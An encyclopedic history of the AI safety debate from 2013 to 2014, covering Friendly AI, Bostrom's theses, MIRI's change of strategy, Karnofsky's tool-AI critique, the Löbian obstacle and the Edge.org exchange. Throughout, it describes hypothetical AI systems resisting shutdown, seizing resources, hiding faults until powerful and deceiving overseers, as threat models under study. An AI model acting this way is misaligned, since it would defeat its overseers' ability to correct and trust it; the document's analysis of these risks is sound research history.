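# The AI safety debate since 2013: early concerns, communities and changing terms

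## The people and ideas in place by 2013

AI safety is work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. People have disagreed about which harms it covers for about as long as they have used the phrase. Some mean mainly the risk that a very capable future machine could escape human control. Others include biased software, lost privacy and accidents with products already on sale. Since 2013, people have debated both the dangers themselves and which of them should count as AI safety problems.

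Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found that researchers still had no agreed boundary for the field. The two philosophers think most researchers would accept, if asked, that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety. Yet many of the same researchers treat work on algorithmic bias or privacy as marginal, or as part of a different field. That field is usually called AI ethics and covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use.

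In 2013 neither label had settled, and the people most worried about advanced AI mostly used other words.

### The words in use

The main term was Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a 2001 design study, Eliezer Yudkowsky capitalized the F to mark a technical sense, an AI that is benevolent by design. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues later defined it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". They added this condition because they expected such an AI to rewrite its own code, perhaps a million times, and good motives would be of little use if they did not survive the rewriting. The term entered the standard university textbook on AI, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in its 2009 edition. It was still in use in 2013, when the author note in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky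 AI-Foom Debate* called Yudkowsky the foremost researcher on the subject.

"Existential risk" also had a fixed meaning. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, introduced the term in 2002 for a risk that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It covers more than extinction; the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry also includes permanent global totalitarianism. By March 2013 the term had appeared in a policy journal, where Bostrom (2013) argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that on many theories of value even a small reduction in such risk is worth an enormous amount. Bostrom also gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, and deliberately left open how anyone might build one. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought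 the word to a wider public.

In 2013 the term "alignment" was not yet common. Today it means the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, uses a slightly broader definition, under which a system is aligned if it behaves according to the values of some person, some institution or humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky and colleagues described the whole problem in a 2010 paper without using the word, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called it "the value-loading problem". The term "AI safety" appears once in the 2010 paper, in a list of what the institute behind the paper already had to offer.

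### The worry in four steps

This vocabulary was based on one argument. Machines may come to exceed human ability, and a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. Most goals give a machine reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and a mistake in the goals might be impossible to correct.

At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal was to play chess and which was intelligent enough to pursue that goal in the wider world (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Real chess programs do none of this because they can only play chess, so the example assumes a machine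 with far wider abilities.

The case for expecting such machines dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. The new machine could then design a better one again, and Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and colleagues thought it might be sudden, because if software is what is missing, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time somebody finds it. They granted that progress would tend to slow as the easy improvements ran out, and they did not claim to know the date. The rest of the argument does not strictly need an explosion, only a machine good enough at planning that people cannot easily overrule it.

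Bostrom thought there was no reason to count on a highly intelligent machine coming to value anything beyond chess. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal. Even if there are moral truths, and every fully rational being who grasped them would act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. The thesis is only about what is possible, and it does not imply that designers could easily give a machine the goal they chose. Bostrom added that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with humane values.

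The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some of a machine's behavior can be predicted even though its final goal can be almost anything, because certain means are useful whatever the goal. Bostrom listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources. The chess robot has no fear of death, but it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then no longer play chess. It has no greed either, but *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, argues that it would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. Yudkowsky and colleagues put this part of their argument under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". People need energy and raw materials to live, and a sufficiently powerful machine might use them for its own goal instead.

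Giving a machine a modest goal may not stop it from seeking resources. Bostrom considered a machine told to make just 32 paperclips. It could keep spending resources on checking its count, and then on checking the check, as long as no other action scored higher. But he noted that a machine with equally powerful rivals, or without easy ways of getting resources, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more. Knowing that a machine would seek resources is also not enough to predict how it would do so.

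The fourth step follows from the third. People can stop ordinary software and fix it when it goes wrong, but a robot whose goal is chess has a reason to prevent the fix, because a future version that cared about something else would play less chess. It might also hide the problem. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI could imitate a safe one until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to. Nate Soares and colleagues later looked for a way to make such a machine leave its off-switch alone, and Burden and colleagues summarise the problems they found. If the machine's goals give shutdown too little value, it resists. If they give it too much, the machine has a reason to force its overseers to press the button. If they make it exactly indifferent, it has a reason to take large gambles and get itself shut down whenever they fail.

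Supporters of Friendly AI were relying on the same tendency of an AI to protect its goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared a well-made AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. An AI that protected the wrong goals would be disastrous, so they put great weight on getting the goals right before it became powerful.

Omohundro had expected listeners to accept his argument and start discussing safe designs. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that some audience members instead stood up, red in the face, and screamed, although his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic. The argument assumes the machine is an agent that always picks the action best suited to its goal, which people still dispute.

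### A small network

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety tradition to philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In 2013 the tradition consisted of a few small organisations, a web forum and a young charitable movement.

The oldest organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated purpose until 2006 was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Only later did it turn to the danger of other people building such a system badly. It ran annual conferences called Singularity Summits and a programme for visiting fellows. It took its present name at the start of 2013, and during that year it cut back its public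 outreach in favour of mathematical research.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, in 2005. Its brief was wider, covering threats to humanity's long-term prospects in general, including advanced AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) dates its founding to 2012 and names the founders as the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The centre launched in July 2013. Rees took the risk seriously but was sceptical of the singularity, the idea of a point past which technical progress becomes incomprehensibly fast. Burden and colleagues quote him placing its best-known forecasters on, or even beyond, "the visionary fringe".

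The rationalists were a looser group who gathered on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in February 2009 and seeded with his earlier blog posts. They wrote about cognitive biases, probability and decision theory, and often about AI. The Singularity Institute also found recruits on the forum, where many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, published a post that divided the movement's concerns into poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future and its own growth. AI came under the long-term future. The belief that improving that future is a key moral priority later became known as longtermism. The movement became a main source of money for AI safety only after 2013.

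These were largely the same people. Yudkowsky had founded both the institute and the forum. The economist Robin Hanson, who had argued with him at length about how fast AI might improve, was a research associate of Bostrom's institute. Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre, and he and the investor Peter Thiel were the community's two main early funders. The *Timeline of AI safety* notes the community's close ties in those years to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Those ties did not help its standing with academics who found transhumanism embarrassing.

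Very few people worked on the problem full time, and there was little money. "We are too small to carry out all the needed research ourselves," Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010. In 2011 their institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. Its Canadian sister organisation gave a $10,000 prize to Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

### People who used other words

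By 2013, machine ethicists had long been asking how machines should make moral decisions. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term "machine ethics" in 1987, when he argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to. The field took shape at a 2005 symposium of the main American AI association, and in 2008 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book on building artificial moral agents.

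This work and Friendly AI were not sharply separated. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook, Bostrom and Yudkowsky began with the example of a bank that uses a learning algorithm to screen mortgage applications. The bank has hidden the applicants' race from the algorithm, yet approvals for black applicants keep falling. If the algorithm is an opaque neural network, nobody may ever learn why. If it uses a more transparent method, an auditor might discover that it relies on the addresses of people who had lived in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call for algorithms that people can inspect, predict and protect from manipulation, and for a human being who answers for failures. They then discuss machines smarter than people, and apply the phrase "AI ethics" to those as well. These two founders of the existential-risk tradition plainly saw the biased mortgage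 algorithm as part of the same subject, but a single chapter is limited evidence, and the research programmes that Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed in 2010 included nothing on discrimination.

Most academic AI researchers used neither vocabulary. They were trying to make systems work, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky complained that machine learning journals focused more on how an algorithm ran on bigger computers than on whether an adversary could fool it. From 2012 the field was excited about deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. The theory behind the safety concerns had little to do with deep learning. Omohundro had said that the same pressures would apply whether a machine ran on neural nets or theorem provers. The argument therefore covered many kinds of AI, but it offered a researcher training a neural network very little to act on.

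Engineers of power plants, aircraft and industrial machinery had long used the word "safety" and had official definitions of it. The *IEC61508 Guide*, a guide to an international standard for electronic control systems, defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to people's health, whether caused directly or through damage to property or the environment. A US military definition, which appears in NIST's *safety* entry, counts damage to property and the environment as harms in their own right. The word "unacceptable" in the first definition allows for some risk. Somebody sets a tolerable level, and the engineer shows that a particular system, in a particular use, stays below it. Human extinction would certainly count as harm under either definition, but the mortgage applicant's unfair rejection would not obviously count.

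Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubted that the methods of safety engineering would carry over to AI. Nuclear reactor designers list the things that could happen inside a reactor, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and make each of them survivable. Nobody can write that list for a machine that acts across thousands of situations its makers never imagined, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted to verify what the machine was trying to do. Engineers have also objected to how AI researchers use the word "safety". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the meanings of the word used in AI seldom overlap with its meaning in safety-critical fields, and may directly contradict it.

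## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changes course, 2012–2013

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, which many of the institute's supporters read. Karnofsky was co-founder and co-executive director of GiveWell, which advises donors on which charities do the most good. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. He thought donors who cared about existential risk would do better to put their money in a fund and wait.

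He had already interviewed the institute in February 2011, and the record is on the website of Open Philanthropy (2011), the funder he later helped to run. He conceded at the time that his intuitions did not count for much because he knew so little about AI. It bothered him more that people better placed to judge the institute's arguments mostly ignored them. After another year of conversations, he concluded that his objections were more than a layman's misunderstandings.

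### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky first imagined that the institute had built a machine far more intelligent than any human, with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the machine on. The programmers might have written down their values correctly but failed to foresee where those values would lead. Or the values might be fine but the machine's picture of the world wrong, in a way that nobody noticed until the machine had already changed a great deal. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. His intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and this plan left no room for tests.

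Karnofsky thought there was a safer way to build such a machine. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong repost (2012) of this part of the critique, contrasts a "tool" with an "agent". Both use the data they have to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, has no goal that it could advance by tricking a driver. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings to get another.

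Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software could run this way, and he saw no reason why artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, should be different. He thought an AGI tool could help researchers with the theory of Friendliness, and that their earlier work might be useless by comparison. In a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, which GiveWell (2011) published, he had compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

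Supporters had told Karnofsky that an AI would have to improve itself to become powerful, and that this would make it an agent. He replied that programmers could run the improvement process for a set number of rounds and then take out a tool. Others had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that the right response would be security measures to stop them.

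He also gave odds of over 90 per cent that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or nearly meaningless. Programmers judged the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was to people, and good conduct might likewise come with competence.

The rest of the critique, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012), concerned the organisation itself. Karnofsky wrote that few impressive people had endorsed the institute's specific views. Its staff published little and spent much of their time writing blog posts and training people in rationality, for which they seemed to think they had an unusual gift. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he did not think that writing well about rationality showed that the writer was more rational, any more than good essays on basketball would show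 that the writer could play. He also cited the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered only the point about tools. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he argued that a tool sounds safe because people describe it in English, and that this seeming safety disappears when someone tries to write the program. In the last step, for example, the machine explains its plan to the user. The full explanation of a cure for cancer or a chess move might be billions of steps long, so the machine has to choose what to say. To do that, it needs a standard for choosing and a model of the user.

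One of the LessWrong commenters had given an example of how that might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will soon die of it and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable, because it has predicted that he will then kill himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A programmer could instead score the machine on how good the outcome is for the patient, but then it might lie to him because the lie leads to a better result. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool would need the same experts as an agent, people trained to see what a piece of mathematics would do in the world.

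He was less persuaded than Karnofsky that tools were the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without the user's approval. He argued that people notice the programs that require their approval and forget the far larger number that don't.

In July 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, responded to criticism of the institute in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* and accepted much of it. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and that it lacked impressive endorsements and had not tried very hard to get them. He wrote that its people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had at times been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. He also reported that two former employees had taken money from the institute, which had won judgments against both and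 recovered several thousand dollars. At least three staff members now checked the accounts.

He defended the time the institute had spent on blogs and conferences. He said a serious research team would need a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and the institute had to find both first. He also denied that its case depended on a sudden intelligence explosion. He added that there were strong incentives to build agents rather than tools, and that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

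Both men also said that Karnofsky had misread the institute's mission, which was to host experts on the whole problem of AI risk, whatever design turned out best. Karnofsky replied that this broader mission required a much stronger record, because donors would have to trust the institute to choose the best means of reducing AI risk. If a group promises one specific piece of theory, donors can check whether it delivers.

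The argument about tools looks different now that language models can be run as either tools or agents. By default, a language model is close to the tool Karnofsky described. A user asks a question, the model returns text, and the user decides what to do with it. To turn the model into an agent, a programmer connects it to software that carries out its suggestions, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the results back to it. The same model does the calculating in both cases. Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting can be separated, and that a very general system could be useful as a tool. But turning a tool into an agent is so easy that the distinction offers no lasting protection. Companies run these models as agents because customers want the work done, much as Muehlhauser expected. Karnofsky had also assumed that a tool would show its reasoning openly. Language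 models do this unreliably, since a model's explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer.

### A new name and a narrower programme

In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI said its market research had favoured a bland name. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for a body whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and university departments tend to have very general names for the same reason.

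That April, in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) announced that it would focus on research. It had previously also run a conference and rationality training, but it no longer ran the conference, and a new organisation called the Center for Applied Rationality had taken over the training. MIRI would also put less effort into public outreach, because it doubted that more outreach would achieve much and because the centres at Oxford and Cambridge were already doing it with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

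MIRI then divided its research into three kinds. Expository research explained existing arguments clearly, and MIRI thought it had enough of that for the moment, with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the way. Strategic research asked how AI would develop and what people could usefully do about it. MIRI valued this work but said very few people could do it well, and that newcomers could not easily catch up because hardly anyone had written down the earlier analysis.

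MIRI thought it had an advantage over everyone else in the third kind, Friendly AI research, because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical side. Some of the problems in this research were still philosophical, such as how to work out what people would value if they knew more and thought longer, and nobody could yet state them precisely. Other problems were already mathematical, and MIRI chose to start with those.

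MIRI changed course mainly because it expected mathematicians to pay attention to its work. An academic had to accept several disputed assumptions, including the orthogonality thesis, to take an interest in a strategic paper on AI risk. But a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without caring whether it mattered to the future of humanity. When MIRI posted a draft of a recent result, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours. Workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each. The first, held in November 2012 with four participants, had produced a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. This logic partly avoids the limit set by Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences.

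The plan addressed part of Karnofsky's critique. The staff would now spend their time on research, and theorems are easier to evaluate than a promise to save the world. But Karnofsky had also said that the theory of Friendliness was probably the wrong thing to work on, and MIRI had just committed itself further to that work.

### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's list of problems included the Löbian obstacle, named after the logician Martin Löb. It concerns an AI that can replace itself with a better version but must first verify that the replacement is safe.

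Suppose the AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and that all its proofs use one fixed set of axioms and rules, called T. It designs a successor that is quicker at finding proofs but follows the same rule. Before it hands over control, it has to prove that the successor will be safe too. It cannot go through the successor's actions one at a time, because a cleverer machine will do things its predecessor did not think of. So it tries a general argument:

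1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The AI cannot prove the second line, though it looks harmless. Löb showed in 1955 that if a system T, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. Suppose S is the false statement that 0 equals 1. If T could prove that its own proofs are always right, it could prove "if T proves S, then S is true", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 equals 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are always right, so the AI would have to prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor.

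The first AI could approve a successor that used T if its own system were stronger, consisting of T and an extra axiom that whatever T proves is true. But that successor could approve only a machine with a weaker system than its own, and each later machine would face the same limit. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had imagined an AI rewriting itself perhaps a million times, so the loss at each step mattered.

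People trust their future selves well enough without such proofs. Yudkowsky worried that small risks would add up when a machine rewrote itself repeatedly. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the chance of at least one corruption over a million rewrites would be about 63 per cent. He wanted the core of the process to be as reliable as a theorem. The obstacle is a real result about machines that demand proof, but it was much less clear whether anyone would build such a machine. Today's companies train new models without requiring proofs about them from the old ones.

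### What they still disagreed about in October 2013

Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 27 October 2013 to discuss the new strategy. He brought two Stanford researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had also commented on a draft of the 2012 critique. MIRI's transcript (2014) is 62 pages long, and MIRI's summary (2014) lists the points on which they still disagreed.

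Karnofsky wanted to know whether the technical work would help anyone, and whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself or produce results for others. Yudkowsky had little hope that producing results for others would work. He did not expect that he could give an AGI project a set of theorems thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and make its machine safe. He thought the builders would have to take the problem seriously from the start. Steinhardt thought safety could be introduced later if researchers did more technical work, and he doubted that mathematicians were the best people to do it.

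The participants spent much of the meeting discussing an example in which an AI makes people happy, but can do so only by making them smile. Its programmers test it 10,000 times and it works. Then it becomes far more powerful and covers everything in smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI that could not tell happiness from a smile would be too crude to become powerful. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could tell the difference perfectly well, but that the programmers had misunderstood it because their tests had never shown which of the two it was pursuing.

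He thought a machine could notice and correct false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but that an error in its goal would produce no such evidence. Amodei suspected that many unsafe systems would fail before they became dangerous, because safety and working properly would tend to go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work properly to be safe, but thought it could work properly and still be unsafe.

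Steinhardt hoped that machines could learn people's goals by watching them, as a program might infer what a driver cares about from how she drives. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that learned to predict human approval would also learn all the ways of fooling people into approving. Steinhardt granted that he knew of nobody working on the general problem of getting an AI to infer the right goals, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in thirty years. He was wrong, because within a few years several laboratories were training systems on people's judgements. However, his worry about fooling people applies directly to their method.

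Yudkowsky was also too pessimistic about tools. He said a "goal-free oracle", a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own, might be possible but would take fifty years longer than Friendly AI. Machines that answer questions on almost any subject arrived within about a decade, and nobody has yet built a Friendly AI. He could reply that he meant a system that could design an aircraft or a better version of itself, and that a system doing this must pursue goals internally. That part of the dispute is still open. But Steinhardt and Amodei, who had called a question-answering system relatively plausible, were closer to what happened.

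The two sides also disagreed about how much help academics needed. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that researchers could turn a problem described in plain English into mathematics themselves, while Yudkowsky thought that MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before passing it on. If Steinhardt and Amodei were right, MIRI's 2013 strategy put its scarcest effort into work that others would gladly have done.

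The following January Steinhardt suggested another way to win researchers over. According to MIRI's notes (2014), he advised starting from badly engineered systems and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones, then asking how to avoid "unacceptable software errors". Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people had not been excited by it. Steinhardt's version would have brought the institute closer to the engineers' idea of safety, which distinguishes unacceptable risks from tolerable ones.

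### The return to the public

MIRI stayed mainly a technical research institute for the rest of the decade. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's organisation, recommended grants to it of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. During 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, a change that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). The institute had come to expect human extinction if AI development continued, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until such systems were much better understood. It planned to continue some technical research. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could make a difference in policy. The question was fair, since MIRI had chosen mathematics in 2013 partly because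 its people were unusually good at it.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that developers using current methods train a machine until it performs well, without choosing its goals or being able to tell what they are. This applies the smiling-face argument to the way companies actually build AI. Some critics complained that the book offers almost no empirical evidence. Its defenders replied that an argument about a machine nobody has built must rest partly on logic.

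MIRI's fear had changed very little since 2013, but its remedy had shifted from mathematics to asking governments to stop the companies building AI. The mathematical programme assumed that somebody would eventually build AI slowly and from the ground up, guided by theorems. Muehlhauser had told Karnofsky in 2013 that the fastest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", and the industry took a similar route. MIRI's theorems were of little use to companies that worked that way. Asking governments to stop them is closer to what Karnofsky had recommended in 2012 for reckless builders, when he favoured security measures over a theory of Friendliness. It also depends on persuading large numbers of people to act, which Karnofsky and Amodei had thought fairly easy in 2013 and Yudkowsky had thought hard.

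## Superintelligence and the argument on Edge.org, 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain on 3 July 2014. In August it reached seventeenth on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books. By November scientists and writers were arguing about its subject on Edge.org, a website where they comment on one another's ideas. Several explained why they were not worried.

### What the book added

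Much of the book's basic argument was already in print. Bostrom had published the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses in 2012, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues had described a machine that hides its faults until it is strong. The book combined these ideas with a long account of how a superintelligence might arise and what people could do beforehand.

Bostrom distinguished when a machine would match human beings from how long it would then take to far surpass them, two questions that people often confused. He did not commit himself on the first, saying it might take years, most of the century or several centuries. But he expected an intelligence explosion to make the second stage short. If that stage took decades, people could watch early machines misbehave and correct them, but if it took weeks, they might have to get the goals right before they had seen any machine of that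 kind.

He called this the control problem. One approach is to limit what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet. Bostrom doubted that such limits would hold for long against a machine much cleverer than its guards, so it would also need goals compatible with human survival. But goals that sound harmless in English tend to have unintended consequences once a programmer turns them into code. Even a machine clever enough to see that its programmers had meant something else would still pursue the goal they had given it.

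Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their servant. One suggests learning how to tame an owl before they bring home an egg. The others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough. Bostrom dedicated the book to the sparrow who objected.

### Hawking and Musk

Most people heard about the danger from more famous people. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, told CNBC in June 2014 that there were "potentially dangerous" things out there, and he mentioned films about them. In August he endorsed Bostrom's book and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The physicist Stephen Hawking had co-written an article that year with two other physicists and Stuart Russell, urging people to take superintelligent machines seriously. In December he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".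 He said it would redesign itself faster and faster and that people could not compete because biological evolution is slow.

NeuroLogica Blog's *The Future Threat of AI* (2014) quotes both men and predicts that the story will distract the media for a day or two. Their fame gave the subject an audience that Bostrom could not have reached alone, but that audience heard little of his reasoning. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) complains that most people probably learned only that Stephen Hawking found AI scary. Hawking's remark to the BBC included the point about self-improvement but left out the one about goals, which explains why an improved machine would be dangerous.

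### Lanier's myth

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, disliked the remarks Musk and Hawking had made by that autumn. He had once been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face-recognition software, and he did not object to the technology. He visited Edge's editor, John Brockman, in San Francisco and talked about the subject for an hour without interruption. Brockman published the talk on 14 November, invited replies of up to 500 words, and listed eighteen people as commenters.

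Lanier (2014) said in *The Myth Of AI* that AI was fascinating and useful as a set of techniques. The harm, he said, came from a story people told about it, in which engineers were creating a new form of life that would surpass humanity. He thought people who had rejected traditional religion were rebuilding it in this story, with an end of days and a supreme being to hold in awe. In his view, AI was a bigger threat as a "fake thing" than it would be if it were real.

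Lanier feared "a rise of nonsense" more than a rise of evil. Some of the damage he described was to AI research itself. Every few years researchers promised too much, investors and governments lost patience, and the "AI winter" that followed wrecked careers. He thought users were harmed too, because they defer to a program when they think it is intelligent. His example was Netflix, whose recommendations distracted viewers from how few films it had to stream. He also pointed out that a recommendation system learns from choices it has already influenced. Without a group of people who have never seen its suggestions, nobody can tell how much it is measuring tastes and how much it is manipulating them.

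Lanier addressed the idea of an AI takeover by imagining cheap little drones that could kill people. Teenagers, terrorists or an AI might send them out. Since the drones would be just as deadly in each case, he concluded that society should control the drones, and that worrying about the algorithm was a misdirection.

Luke Muehlhauser, still MIRI's executive director, replied to the Edge discussion in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He addressed Lanier's point about drones only in a footnote, comparing it to saying that humans rule the planet because of their hands and not their intelligence. Lanier was right about his own example, in which the drones already exist and anyone can use them. But the example leaves out Bostrom's worry, a machine that can work out for itself which tools it needs and how to get them. Controlling one kind of drone would do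 little to stop such a machine.

### Dominance and malice

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thought that people who feared an AI takeover were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal and does not supply the goal itself. He argued that despots want to dominate because natural selection built that desire into humans, and that machines have no such history. He found it telling that few prophets of AI imagined it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to rule anybody.

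Muehlhauser was glad that Pinker accepted the orthogonality thesis, and said that MIRI did not expect machines to be despots either. MIRI worried about instrumental convergence. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to get rid of people, because people might build nuclear bombs or a rival AI. MIRI later added a comparison with invasive species, which can drive their competitors to extinction without hating them.

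This is a good answer to Pinker's comment, because a machine with no lust for power can still have a reason to acquire it. But it does not fully support Muehlhauser's claim that taking over the world would help with almost any goal. Pi is a convenient example because the calculation never ends and can always use another computer. A machine told to wash tonight's dishes has far less to gain. Muehlhauser referred readers to Bostrom's book for modest goals like that one. Pinker and Russell were still discussing the existential threat in June 2020, on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020).

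The philosopher John Searle had raised a related objection that October, in a review of Bostrom's book. He argued that computers are not conscious, so they have no real motives and cannot set out to destroy anyone. He would not say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had literally played chess. MIRI asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard while Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. MIRI argued that they would care how well Deep Blue chose its moves, not whether it was really "playing". Searle's review did not mention that the book had taken no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

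### Moore's law and the dates

The theoretical physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that people worried about AI at all, because "all they seem to offer is a prediction based on Moore's law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Smolin's complaint fits the inventor Ray Kurzweil fairly well. Kurzweil reasoned from exponential trends that a machine would pass for human in conversation by about 2029 and that the singularity would follow in the mid-2040s.

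Muehlhauser first replied that neither MIRI nor Bostrom argued this way. He said that some kinds of hardware and software had improved exponentially and others had not, and that most branches of AI had no good measure of progress. Kevin Kelly, a writer and former editor of *Wired* magazine, agreed that such a measure was missing. In his own contribution to the exchange, reposted on his website, The Technium, as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, he reported asking AI researchers whether performance was improving exponentially. They told him that inputs such as processors and data were, but that nobody had a way to measure intelligence. Kelly concluded that people had decades to prepare. That does not follow, because without a measure nobody could know that progress would stay slow either.

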